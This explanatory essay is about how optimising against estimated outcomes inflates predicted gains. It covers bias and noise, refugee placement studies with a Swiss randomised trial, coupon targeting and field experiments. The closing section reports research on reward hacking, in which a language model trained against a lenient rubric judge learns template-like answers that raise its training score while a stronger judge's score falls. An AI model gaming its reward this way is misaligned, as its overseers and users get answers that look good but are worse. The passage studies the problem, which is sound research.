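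$$R(x,t)=\underbrace{\hat Q(x,t)-\bar Q(x,t)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\bar Q(x,t)-Q^*(x,t)}_{\text{bias}}$$

The bootstrap is a common test of stability. The analyst samples the existing records with replacement to make a new file of the same size, refits the model to it, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The spread of the results estimates the size of the noise, but the spread contains no information about the bias, which is the same in every refit.

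In the dose example, with 1,000 records and outcomes varying by chance by 50 points either way, 95% of refitted lines would predict between about 94 and 105 at the full dose. With 100,000 records, the range would narrow to between 99 and 100. The true outcome is 0, so more data make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

Bastani and colleagues describe how Ahani and colleagues used this check on their placement tool for an American resettlement agency, in an account published in 2021. Ahani's team refitted their model on many bootstrap samples and scored the same optimised placements with each refit. The predicted gains were all positive and close together, which they took as evidence of robustness. But in Bastani and colleagues' own refugee simulation, refits of a similar model still predicted gains even though no placement policy could raise employment.

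This use of the bootstrap does not remove the ordinary optimizer's curse either. Refits scatter around the original estimate, which includes whatever luck made it the winner. In the earlier example with three equally good options, the winning estimate averaged 0.85 when the true value was zero. Resampling the winner's data gives estimates that centre on the same inflated figure.

Other uses of the bootstrap do address the noise. *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making* proposes a bootstrap correction and reports that it works in most of the marketing problems it studies, which include A/B tests and personalised targeting. Bastani and colleagues object that such corrections generally assume unbiased predictions. That assumption is safe for the averages in an A/B test but much less so for a targeting model's predictions.

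Flexible models can also make the same error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained ten neural networks on the same artificial data, changing only the random elements of training. In one region the true curve was hard to learn, and regularisation kept the networks from fitting it, although networks of this type can in principle represent such curves. The networks missed the curve in much the same way, so their predictions varied little there. That variation is the usual measure of the model's own uncertainty, which therefore appeared low, and the misfit looked like noise in the outcomes.

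The variation among the ten networks' predictions also understated the noise in the fit itself, because all ten were trained on one dataset. When the researchers trained networks on 20 separate datasets, the predictions varied more than those of the ten networks or of bootstrap ensembles. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the variation within such ensembles as a lower bound on a model's uncertainty.

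### Why separate samples can share one error

Now suppose the analyst fits model 1 on one sample to choose a policy π̂<sub>1</sub>, and model 2 on another sample to evaluate it. Both models come from the same family. Write each residual as a shared bias *B* plus that sample's own noise, *N*<sub>1</sub> or *N*<sub>2</sub>. If model 1 evaluates its own policy, the optimistic bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[B(X,\hat\pi_1(X))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[N_1(X,\hat\pi_1(X))\bigr]$$

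and if model 2 evaluates it, the optimistic bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[B(X,\hat\pi_1(X))\bigr]$$

The second sample removes the noise term, because *N*<sub>2</sub> is unrelated to the choice. The shared bias remains, and optimising with model 1 tends to select decisions for which that bias is high.

Suppose everyone in two towns, A and B, has a true 50% chance of work. The model family overestimates that chance by 4 points in A and underestimates it by 4 in B, no matter how many records are used. Noise independently moves each estimate up or down by 6 points with equal probability. Model 1 then chooses A three times in four.

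| Shared bias (A, B) | Noise | How often model 1 chooses A | Overestimate by model 1 | Overestimate by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | ±6 | 50% | 3 | 0 |
| +4, −4 | ±6 | 75% | 5 | 2 |
| +4, −4 | ±0.6 | 100% | 4 | 4 |

Splitting the data solves the problem when there is no shared bias, but with shared bias it only reduces the overestimate from 5 points to 2. The last row has a hundred times as many records, which makes the noise ten times smaller. Model 1 now picks the overrated town every time, so the overestimate from the separate evaluation rises to 4 points.

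Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) explain in *Assumption Lean Regression* that linear regressions on separate samples all estimate the same line, the one that would best fit the whole population. If the true relationship is curved, that line is wrong, and the regressions share its error. Standard errors leave this error out because they measure how far a fitted line tends to fall from the population's best line.

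The best line's errors also average zero over the population and have no correlation with any input in the model. Berk and colleagues stress that this follows from the fitting, whatever the true relationship is. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing about whether a straight line is right by finding that the errors average zero and don't rise or fall steadily with age or years of schooling.

The best line depends on where the past data fall, which can expose the problem. If the earlier trial had spread its doses evenly between 0.98 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, the line would predict about 75 at the full dose instead of 99.5. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification by this dependence, since a correct model has the same target wherever the observations lie.

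This suggests comparing fits from different regions of the data instead of from random halves. In the dose example, two random halves of an unlimited dataset both give a slope of 99.5. Fitting only the doses below 0.9 gives 101, the top tenth gives 95.4, and the top hundredth gives 50. Even this check needs plenty of data, because with 1,000 noisy records the difference between 101 and 95.4 would be smaller than its standard error. Berk and colleagues also warn against repeatedly repairing a model in response to such findings, because the search can invalidate later inferences from the same data.

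Evaluating with a different kind of model helps only if the two kinds make different mistakes. In the dose example, even the curve with a squared term would support the dose chosen using the line.

Curth and van der Schaar tested this dependence on model type in simulations. They compared ten candidate models of a treatment's effect, half built from linear regressions and half from boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees). They scored the candidates using other models, which they fitted on separate data. When the best candidate didn't score highest, the one that did tended to be of the same type as the scoring model, whether linear or tree-based. They call this "congeniality bias". It was generally weaker for methods that scored the candidates against adjusted observed outcomes, including one that uses the AIPW correction.

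### When the model family contains the truth

A flexible enough family of models would remove the bias that a straight-line model keeps however much data it has. Random forests and boosted trees can approximate almost any relationship if they have enough data. With limited data, they would also fit the noise unless they were regularised, and regularisation introduces its own bias. Bastani and colleagues' ridge regression example shows that this bias can produce a spurious gain even when every premise of the argument holds.

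In that example, a lottery sends nearly everyone to town B (*t* = 1) and very few people to town A (*t* = 0). Each refugee's score *x* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the model is

$$\hat Q(x,t)=\beta_1 t+\beta_2 x+\beta_3 tx$$

The true coefficients are 0, *b* and 0, with *b* positive, so the expected outcome is *bx* in either town and targeting has no value.

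For a record from B, *x* and *tx* are the same number. The data therefore determine the sum β<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub> = *b* very well, but contain little information about how to divide it. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. If *b* is 10, the correct pair (10, 0) has a sum of squares of 100, while (5, 5) has a sum of 50 and fits the records from B equally well. The penalty therefore favours an even split. It also shrinks each half from *b*/2 to *b*/(2 + λ), which is a small change when λ is small.

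The model now predicts *bx* in B and *bx*/2 in A, so it sends people with positive scores to B and people with negative scores to A. For a standard normal score, the average of *x* counted only where it is positive (and as zero elsewhere) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The negative side contributes the same amount with a minus sign. The predicted average outcome is therefore

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{2\pi}}-\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}=\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.2\,b$$

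The true average is zero under every policy, including the historical one, so the whole 0.2*b* is a spurious gain.

Suppose the lottery sent 1% of people to A. The model's bias then adds only 0.0025*b*² to the mean squared error on past data, or 0.25% of the variance that the score produces. Separate large samples give nearly the same split, so the estimated gain is nearly the same in each. The calibration test that the dose example failed does not detect the bias here either. With an exact half split, predictions match average outcomes to within 0.007*b* at every predicted value, because people in B greatly outnumber those in A wherever the error is large.

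### How much the ridge example proves

The spurious gain depends on how strong the penalty is compared with the share of records from A. If that share is 1% and the sample is unlimited, the ridge solution gives these figures:

| Penalty λ | Slope in A (truth: *b*) | Slope in B (truth: *b*) | Spurious gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50*b* | 0.95*b* | 0.18*b* |
| 0.01 | 0.67*b* | 1.00*b* | 0.13*b* |
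| 0.001 | 0.92*b* | 1.00*b* | 0.03*b* |
| 0 | *b* | *b* | 0 |

Bastani and colleagues keep the bias from vanishing as the number of records *N* grows by shrinking the share from A in proportion to 1/√*N* and the penalty in proportion to 1/*N*<sup>1/4</sup>. The penalty shrinks more slowly than the share, so it continues to outweigh it. The error on past data goes to zero and refits agree more and more closely, while the bias stays above roughly 0.13*b*. In an ordinary well-specified problem, the share from A would stay fixed and the penalty would fade as records accumulated. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the bias would then vanish.

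For 95% confidence, the conditions of their proof also require about a million records, and its lower limit on the bias becomes positive only at around 14 million. Loose constants in the proof explain much of this, since the table shows the effect without them. But a million records under those conditions would include about 15,000 from A, enough to estimate the slope there accurately with no penalty. An analyst who tuned the penalty on held-out data would probably choose a much smaller one.

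A heavy penalty makes more sense when the signal is weak and records are few. Suppose the outcome is whether a refugee finds a job, about a third do, and *b* is 0.1, so each extra point of score raises the chance of work by 10 percentage points. If A has fewer than about 90 records, halving its slope gives a smaller expected squared error than estimating the slope from those records alone. The spurious gain would be 2 percentage points.

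Capacity limits would reduce the spurious gain much further. The optimised policy sends half of all refugees to town A, which used to receive 1% of them. If A could still take only 1%, it would get those with the lowest scores, and the spurious gain would drop from 0.2*b* to about 0.013*b*. Similar errors in many small towns could still add up.

The result also depends on which town the analyst codes as 1, which is an arbitrary choice. If A is coded as 1 and B as 0, the extra coefficient applies to A, the rare town, and the penalty pulls A's slope towards B's. With a penalty of 0.1 and 1% of records from A, the spurious gain falls from 0.18*b* to about 0.003*b*. But if the score truly mattered only in B, a model with this coding would predict that it mattered almost as much in A, and would miss a real gain from targeting.

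Regularisation can therefore make towns look more different than they are, or more alike. Bastani and colleagues expect that forests and boosted trees can exaggerate the differences, because they too restrain predictions where data are sparse. Bansak and colleagues suspect that their own boosted trees understate the differences, which could make the true gain higher than predicted.

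## Refugee placement, simulated and real

Boosted trees might exaggerate or understate the differences between towns, and research on refugee placement offers evidence on both possibilities. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation in which no placement policy could raise employment. Bansak and colleagues re-evaluated their original predictions on real American placements and tested their method in a randomised trial in Switzerland.

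### Capacity limits and predicted gains

Nine agencies resettle refugees in the United States. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) describes how HIAS, a small one, works. Each week its staff choose families from a pool of new arrivals and match them by hand to one of 20 local offices. They must consider housing, places in English classes and whether an office can support the family's language. About a third of the families have no relatives in the country, so the staff can send these "free cases" to any suitable office.

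When the number of people sent to each town is fixed, employment can rise only if people trade places and some gain more from the trade than others lose. Suppose refugee 1 is in town B and refugee 2 is in town A. The gain from swapping them is

$$Q^*(1,A)+Q^*(2,B)-Q^*(1,B)-Q^*(2,A)$$

Estimating this gain requires four predictions. If each has an independent error of about 5 percentage points, the estimated gain has an error of about 10 points.

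In 2018, Bansak and colleagues predicted a rise from 34% to 48% for the United States, a relative gain of 41%. They also made a prediction for Switzerland, where the government spreads asylum seekers across 26 cantons at random, in proportion to population. They fitted their models to data on people who arrived from 1999 to 2012 and tested them on 888 who arrived in 2013. The predicted employment rate in the third year rose from 15% to 26%, a relative gain of 73%.

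Ahani and colleagues built a placement tool called Annie MOORE, which HIAS began using in May 2018. They had far fewer records, with 2,486 refugees for fitting the model and 498 for testing it. The model was a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero and sets many to exactly zero. It treated 13 of the 20 offices as one place because they had received too few people for separate estimates.

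For the 498 test refugees, the model predicted that 158 would find work under their actual placements, and 159 did. It predicted 213 under the optimised placements, a gain of 35%, or 11 percentage points. Enforcing the rules on language and family support reduced the gain to 32%, and also requiring each office's average family size to be at least as large as before reduced it to 24%. The headline range of 22% to 38% excludes the scenarios with the strictest minimum family size, where the gain was only 7% to 12% and the solver could not place nearly 80 of the 329 families.

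Each team used a single model both to choose the placements and to predict the gain. Bastani and colleagues put the predicted gains in the two papers at 22% to 75%, rounding up the Swiss figure.

These predictions also assumed that the optimiser could see all the arrivals in a quarter or a year before placing anyone, but an agency has to place each week's families without knowing who will come later. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods close to optimising one batch at a time achieve under 90% of the employment possible with hindsight, while the paper's own algorithm achieves over 98%. The shortfall matters because the gain is only a small part of total employment. If 213 predicted jobs fell by a tenth to 192, the gain over 158 would drop from 55 jobs to 34.

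### A world in which placement cannot help

Bastani and colleagues wanted to know what these methods report when the true gain is zero. They generated artificial refugees with the mix of ages, education levels, countries of origin and other traits that Bansak and colleagues had reported. They then sent each refugee at random to one of 43 locations, using the real share of placements at each. The chance of finding work was

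$$Q^*(x,t)=\tfrac12 f_X(x)+\tfrac12 f_L(t)$$

where *f<sub>X</sub>* depends only on the refugee and *f<sub>L</sub>* only on the location. If *c<sub>t</sub>* people go to location *t*, the expected number of jobs under any policy π is

$$\sum_i Q^*\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr)=\tfrac12\sum_i f_X(x_i)+\tfrac12\sum_t c_t\,f_L(t)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on who goes where. Suppose *f<sub>X</sub>* is 0.6 for type 1 refugees and 0.2 for type 2, and *f<sub>L</sub>* is 0.5 for town A and 0.1 for town B. Sending type 1 to A and type 2 to B gives chances of 0.55 and 0.15. The reverse gives 0.35 for both types, so the average is 0.35 either way.

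The researchers fitted each model to 33,000 refugees and used it to place 1,000 new free cases. Each location's capacity was the number of people that the random assignment had sent there. They did this 250 times with three kinds of model:

- a LASSO logistic regression with terms for combinations of traits and locations, like the one Ahani and colleagues used;
- a separate "honest" random forest for each location, which averages many decision trees and uses different records to choose each tree's branches and to estimate the outcomes in them;
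- a separate set of boosted trees for each location, as in the 2018 study.

All three models predicted gains that could not exist. The figure of around 60% comes from the boosted trees, and the other two had a bias that Bastani and colleagues call moderate. Inverse probability weighting (IPW), which uses only the outcomes of people who had already been sent to the recommended location by chance, was right on average but too noisy to be useful.

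The researchers then fitted each kind of model to 250 bootstrap samples of the training data and used the refitted models to score the same placements.

| Model | Spurious gain according to the original fit | Spurious gain according to bootstrap refits |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | Moderate | At least as large |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Boosted trees | Very large, around 60% | Smaller, but still large |

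This ranking isn't a guide to which model to use. With other settings, Bastani and colleagues found larger biases for LASSO and honest forests than for boosted trees. Estimates from bootstrapped forests were sometimes much too high or much too low.

Ahani and colleagues ran a bootstrap check and found that average expected employment was within 2% of the original figure for almost all scenarios. The LASSO model in the simulation looked similarly stable when the whole gain was false.

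### Misspecification and noise in the simulation

Bastani and colleagues attribute the LASSO result to misspecification. A logistic regression adds up effects on the scale of log-odds, but the simulated effects add up in percentage points. The two types of refugee above show how this can create a false gain. Suppose there are equally many of each type, officers assign them to the two towns by coin toss, and the data are unlimited. A logistic regression without combination terms then gives these predictions:

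| | True chance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 in A | 0.55 | 0.564 |
| Type 1 in B | 0.35 | 0.336 |
| Type 2 in A | 0.35 | 0.336 |
| Type 2 in B | 0.15 | 0.164 |

The model wrongly estimates that type 1 benefits more from town A than type 2 does. Optimising on these estimates assigns type 1 to A and type 2 to B, with a predicted average employment rate of 36.4% when the true figure is 35%. Every refit repeats the error. Combination terms could correct it, but the LASSO penalty pulls them towards zero. The false gain here is only 1.4 percentage points, but a more complicated relationship between traits and employment could produce a larger one.

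Boosted trees and honest forests can represent the simulated relationship, so their false gains must come mainly from noise and from the way they handle limited data. The 33,000 records average fewer than 800 per location, and about 28% of those are free cases. Each location's model uses only that location's records to estimate how age or education affects employment. Because the models are trained on different people, their estimates differ slightly, and the optimiser uses these differences to favour one location over another.

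Modest noise can produce a false gain of 60%, which is about 20 percentage points when a third of people find work. The highest of 43 independent, normally distributed errors averages about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. If each refugee could go to their highest-rated location, errors with a standard deviation of about 9 points would be enough. An employment rate calculated from just under 30 people is about that noisy. If all the locations were the same size, capacity limits would barely reduce the false gain, because each location would be the top choice for a similar number of people. Real locations differ in size, and the models make similar errors for similar refugees, so the errors would need to be somewhat larger to produce the same gain.

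The bootstrap results fit this account. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original records and repeats others. Simple averages refitted to these samples still centre on the original estimate, but decision trees can branch differently after small changes in the data, so their refits lose some of the original errors. They keep others because each sample still contains most of the original records.

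But bootstrap refits cannot show exactly how much of the bias comes from each source. Scoring the placements with a model fitted to a new, independent sample would have removed the noise and left only the shared bias. Bastani and colleagues did not report that test, so the simulation doesn't show how large a gain would remain with proper sample splitting. The steps they list also use one training file for all 250 repetitions and change only the arrivals, so the spread of the results is weak evidence of how much the false gain would vary with a different training file.

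The simulated trees may also have been noisier than the original ones. If a model's errors are unrelated to the real differences between locations, adding real differences should raise the predicted gain on average, because the optimiser can exploit both. Models as noisy as the simulated trees should therefore have predicted a gain of at least 60% on the real American data, but the 2018 models predicted 41%. Part of this gap may be because the 2018 study placed whole families, while the simulation placed individuals. Keeping families together gives the optimiser fewer ways to exploit errors.

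### The re-evaluation on American placements

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both teams before publishing it. In response, Bansak and colleagues re-evaluated their predictions with IPW and AIPW. They argue that the agency placed free cases in a way unrelated to their prospects, so each location's share of past placements can serve as the placement probability that both methods require.

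Their first setup keeps the 2018 models, predictions and placements, and covers four quarters of arrivals, of whom 33.7% found work. The second covers all of 2016 and uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a model that adds up many small trees, with a prior that limits how much each can contribute. The researchers optimised the second setup's placements both all at once and in order of arrival.

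The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals. "Pooled" means the researchers combined all locations that each had under 1% of placements into one.

| Setup | Model-based | AIPW | IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Original models, pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| BART, all at once | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
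| BART, all at once, pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| BART, in order of arrival | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| BART, in order of arrival, pooled | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |

The first column is not usually the highest, as it should be if the predictions were badly inflated. Four further specifications estimate each refugee's placement probabilities from their recorded traits, in case officers had considered them. Across all ten specifications, the AIPW estimate is higher than the model-based one seven times, and the IPW estimate does so six times. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original gains did not result from the winner's curse.

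The first row is the most direct test of the 2018 prediction, but it is too imprecise to show whether the predicted gain was real. Its IPW estimate is about as precise as an employment rate measured on 45 people. The AIPW interval for the model's bias ranges from overstating the gain by 18 points to understating it by 10. It includes zero bias, but also an overstatement of 13.2 points, which would make the whole predicted gain spurious.

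A variant called AIPW-local estimates a gain of 10.8 points for the same placements, with a narrower interval (1.1 to 20.6). It replaces a location's overall share of placements with the share of people recommended for that location who actually went there. All ten of its intervals lie above zero, but the ten specifications give only six different results, because some differ only in their placement probabilities, which AIPW-local ignores.

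Pooling changes the policy as well as the estimate. The algorithm can send someone to the group of small locations, but the location within that group is then random. This makes matches between past and recommended placements more common, so the weights are smaller. Pooling also removes the choices for which the model had the least data. With the original models, the AIPW estimate is 3.6 points below the prediction before pooling and 2.1 points above it afterwards. This is the pattern to expect if the model had overrated some small locations, but the intervals are far too wide to confirm that explanation. The BART placements made all at once don't show the same pattern.

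The ten specifications are also not independent, because the two setups cover mostly the same months of arrivals from one agency. A lucky set of matches could therefore raise many of the estimates together. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the variance formula treats each refugee as a separate draw, although officers place families together. The researchers are evaluating a method they developed, but they published the results of every specification, including the weakest.

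They attribute the lack of inflation to the models underestimating the differences between places. Boosted trees shrink each tree's contribution, limit its size and fit it to a random part of the data, which can pull high predictions down. BART also pulls its estimates towards the average, and such shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is reasonable. The second setup uses one shared model for small locations, which makes their predictions more alike. A model could then identify good matches but predict too small a gain from them.

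The BART results for assignment in order of arrival are consistent with this, since the AIPW estimate of the gain is 4.5 points above the prediction, or 8 points with pooling. The original models support it less, because the AIPW estimate was below their prediction before pooling. The simulation shows that boosted trees can also err in the other direction, so the result probably depends on how strongly the analyst regularises them.

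The simulation and the re-evaluation are more compatible than they first appear. The simulation shows that a large predicted gain is weak evidence of a real gain, because the method can predict one even when none exists. Bastani and colleagues say this does not prove the real policies ineffective. The re-evaluation makes a real gain in the American data more likely than not, but does not show its size. It covers only Bansak and colleagues' own agency, so it does not test the 22% to 38% gain predicted for HIAS.

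Bastani and colleagues call this a "medium data" problem. About 30,000 records are enough to fit models that look accurate, but too few to check those models precisely with weighted estimates.

### The Swiss randomised trial

Bansak and colleagues avoided this problem by trying the policy in practice. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly determined whether the recommended canton for each eligible case in Switzerland (one refugee or a family) came from the algorithm or was drawn without employment predictions. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had been used, and the officers followed about 97% of the recommendations.

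The two groups had identical but separate quotas for each canton and origin group, so the algorithm could raise employment only by matching people to places better, as in the simulation. Here the algorithm raised employment, although it had not in the simulation.

| Cases | Gain in share of months employed over three years (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
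| Placed in 2022–2023 | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |

The control group worked in 22.3% of months, so the overall relative gain was about 10%. The interval only just excludes zero. The evidence is stronger for the later group, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They had warned in their analysis plan that the pandemic might weaken models trained on earlier data.

The gain was much smaller than the 11 points predicted for Switzerland in 2018. On the closest comparable measure, the share of individuals in work in the 36th month, it was 4.6 points (interval 0.8 to 8.5). Optimistic bias is only one possible reason, because the trial tested a more restricted policy. The 2018 prediction had no origin-group quotas, so the algorithm could send more people of one nationality to cantons where that nationality did well. The algorithm also placed a whole year's arrivals at once and used more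 information about each person. Conditions had changed too, since about 45% of the trial's control group had work after three years, compared with 15% in the 2018 test data.

A fairer test compares the measured gain with a prediction for the policy that the trial ran. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for the cantons where people went, and compared the averages for the two groups. The predicted gain was 3.0 points and the measured gain was 3.9. If the prediction is treated as fixed, the interval around the measured gain implies that the model overstated the gain by at most about 2 points. This is good evidence against a large bias in that setting, where the same models chose the placements and predicted the gain.

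The model also predicted a gain for the 2020 and 2021 cases, but the measured gain was close to zero. Among the cantons that the algorithm recommended most often, the model's ranking was almost unrelated to who found work. The researchers blame the pandemic, which would make this a case of drift rather than of optimisation exploiting errors. They refitted the models roughly every quarter, but three-year outcomes arrived too late to reveal the change.

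The trial team and the re-evaluation team both included the people who built the algorithm. But the trial team had less room to influence the result, because a computer made the assignments, the employment data came from a government register, and the team registered its main analysis before receiving those data.

Predicted and measured gains may not match as closely under a less restricted policy. The quotas ruled out many placements, and the model had little information about each refugee beyond age, sex, family situation, nationality, language and arrival date. More freedom and more detailed records would let the algorithm find more good matches, but would also lead it to choose more placements that look good only because of prediction errors.

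## Evidence from prices, customer offers and language-model training

Resettlement agencies wait months or years to learn whether a placement worked. A shop sees immediately whether a customer buys, and a company training a language model can have the model's answers graded at any point. Researchers in these fields can therefore compare many optimised policies and judge each by something other than the model used to choose it.

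### Coupons for mayonnaise

In *Optimal Price Targeting*, Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021) studied which households should get a coupon for Hellmann's mayonnaise. They had 22 months of records from 581 households that shopped at four stores in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. A jar normally cost $4.79 and sometimes $3.00. They used the first 15 months of records to fit models of how likely each household was to buy at each price, then assigned each household the price with the higher predicted profit.

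The researchers tried ten kinds of model. Most came in three versions. One used five basic traits, such as income and family size, another used fifteen traits, and the third used fifteen traits plus purchase history. This produced 28 policies.

To estimate profits, the researchers applied inverse probability weighting (IPW) to selected weeks from the last seven months. About 82% of store visits in those weeks were at the regular price and 18% at the discount. If the policy gives a household a coupon, each of its discount visits therefore gets a weight between five and six, and its other visits get a weight of zero. This step does not use the demand model's predictions, so overly optimistic predictions cannot inflate the estimated profit of the model's own policy.

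| Policy | Customer data | Profit per visit (cents) | Compared with a coupon for everyone | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical logit | Basic traits | 7.53 | +16.7% | 0.929 |
| Neural network | Traits and purchase history | 7.41 | +14.9% | 0.931 |
| Nearest neighbours | Traits and purchase history | 7.07 | +9.6% | 0.930 |
| Coupon for everyone | None | 6.45 | | |
| No coupons | None | 5.50 | −14.7% | |
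| Random forest | Basic traits | 5.24 | −18.8% | 0.941 |
| Nearest neighbours | Basic traits | 4.47 | −30.7% | 0.929 |

The hierarchical logit estimates each household's preferences from its own purchases and pulls the estimates towards those for similar households, so it doesn't need purchase history as a separate input. "Fit" is the average probability the model gave to what the household did on a visit in the later months.

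The optimiser can always choose to give everyone a coupon, so each model must predict that its own policy earns at least as much as that blanket coupon. If the predictions were accurate, every policy would in fact earn at least that much, however few traits it used. The worst nearest-neighbour policy earned about 31% less than the blanket coupon, so its predicted gain was too high by at least that much, apart from noise in the profit estimate.

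Across the 28 policies, model fit had almost no correlation with estimated profit (−0.081). The best-fitting model was a random forest, and its policy earned less than sending no coupons.

The measure is part of the problem. On 96% of shopping trips, the household bought no mayonnaise of any brand, so a model that was certain nobody would ever buy any would have scored about 0.96, higher than all 28 models. But log-likelihood, which penalises false certainty heavily, did hardly better, with a correlation of 0.084.

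A more basic reason is that profit depends on how a household responds to the price, which is a small part of what the models had to predict. Suppose a jar costs Hellmann's $2, and the company earns $2.79 on it at the regular price and $1.00 with a coupon. A household that buys on 1% of visits at the regular price and 3% with a coupon is worth 2.79 cents per visit without the coupon and 3 cents with it. If the model predicts 2.5% instead of 3%, the household won't get the coupon. This error of half a percentage point reverses the decision but would barely affect most measures of fit.

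Still, fit was useful for choosing which data to use. When the researchers replaced the basic traits with the full set of traits and purchase history, fit and profit rose for seven of the eight methods they tested with both sets of data. For the eighth, the random forest, profit rose but fit fell.

Sparse data explain little of the shortfall, since neither price had a density ratio above 6. A badly chosen goal explains more, because the researchers tuned the machine-learning models to predict purchases rather than to find profitable prices. Noise probably contributed too, since the average household bought mayonnaise about six times in 22 months, which is very little evidence of how it responds to a discount.

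Misspecification is harder to assess. Discounts almost always came with advertising and a store display, so the data contain little information about the effect of price alone. The researchers averaged over the usual mix of advertising and displays when choosing prices, but treated a coupon as a discount with both when estimating profits. A model that attributed some of the extra sales to the display would therefore undervalue coupons. Two of the policies earned 5.50 cents, the same as sending no coupons, which suggests that they sent few or none.

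The profit estimates also have weaknesses. They assume that the timing of discounts was unrelated to demand. Smith and colleagues tested whether household traits, rival prices, the time of year or the supermarket chain predicted discounts, and found that only the chain did. But everyone in a chain faced the same price in a given week, so the 18,629 visits come from only 39 combinations of chain and week, about seven of which had the discount. The standard errors come from resampling households, so they don't account for an unusually good or bad week. The estimates also ignore stockpiling, so they overstate the profit from coupons if households bought early and then skipped later purchases.

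The best policy's lead is well within the noise, and the optimizer's curse probably inflates it somewhat, because the policy was picked for having the highest of 28 estimates. The gap between the best and worst policies is much too large to explain that way.

### Two experiments on prospective customers

A second study avoids the need for weights. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, first ran a large field experiment with promotions for people who were not yet customers. They used the results to train seven widely used machine-learning methods, each of which produced a targeting policy. They then tested all seven policies in another large field experiment, alongside policies that treated everyone alike.

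With ideal training data, model-driven methods did best. They beat distance-driven methods, which rely on the most similar past cases, and classification methods, which sort people into categories. This advantage vanished when the training data had any of several common problems:

| Problem | What it means | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The policy meets a different mix of people | Drift in the cases |
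| Concept shift | Similar people respond differently than before | Drift in the outcomes |
| Aggregation | The data describe groups instead of individuals | Lost information |
| Imbalance | Some kinds of record greatly outnumber others | Sparse data |

Simester and colleagues explain that model-driven methods make better use of the information in the training data, so their performance falls more when the quality of that data declines. A method that copies the average result of similar people is less affected because it uses less of that information.

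Only the last problem in the table is mainly about sparse data. The covariate shift here changes who receives the offers, whereas optimisation changes which offers they receive. An experiment that assigns a few offers at random also keeps the density ratio low.

The second experiment could reveal problems that held-out data from the first would have missed. Even a weighted estimate from the first experiment would describe only the people and conditions of that experiment. If people had since become less responsive to a discount, the IPW estimate would still reflect their old response, even if it corrected accurately for the change in offers.

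### Language models trained against a score

Training a language model can involve the same kind of optimisation. The prompt is the case, the model's answer is the decision, and a scorer replaces the outcome model. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, which developers fit to people's judgements of earlier answers, or a second language model that checks each answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

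In 2023, Gao and colleagues showed that prolonged training against a reward model first raises and then lowers a separate measure of quality. Yang, Guo and colleagues describe this result in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and found the same pattern with rubric-based rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to set the rewards. Every 20 steps, the model also answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to use throughout training.

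At first, both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score went on rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment with science questions and smaller models:

| Model size and subject | Stronger judge's highest score | Its average over steps 400–600 | Average gap between judges over those steps |
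|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 |

Each peak is the highest of about 30 scores, so luck may have raised it a little. That could explain some of the three-point fall for the largest model in medicine, but could hardly explain the 17-point fall in science.

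A training judge that was too lenient by a constant amount could not have caused the divergence. As Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias would move one curve up or down without making the other fall. Poor transfer from the training questions to the test cannot alone explain the divergence either, because it should have lowered both judges' scores.

A badly chosen goal is the best explanation. Late in the largest model's medical training, about 40% of all criteria were marked as met by the training judge but not by the stronger judge. The model's answers had also become more uniform and template-like. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, for instance, might pass a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the rest of the answer says. Random grading errors would not favour the same habits for hundreds of training steps.

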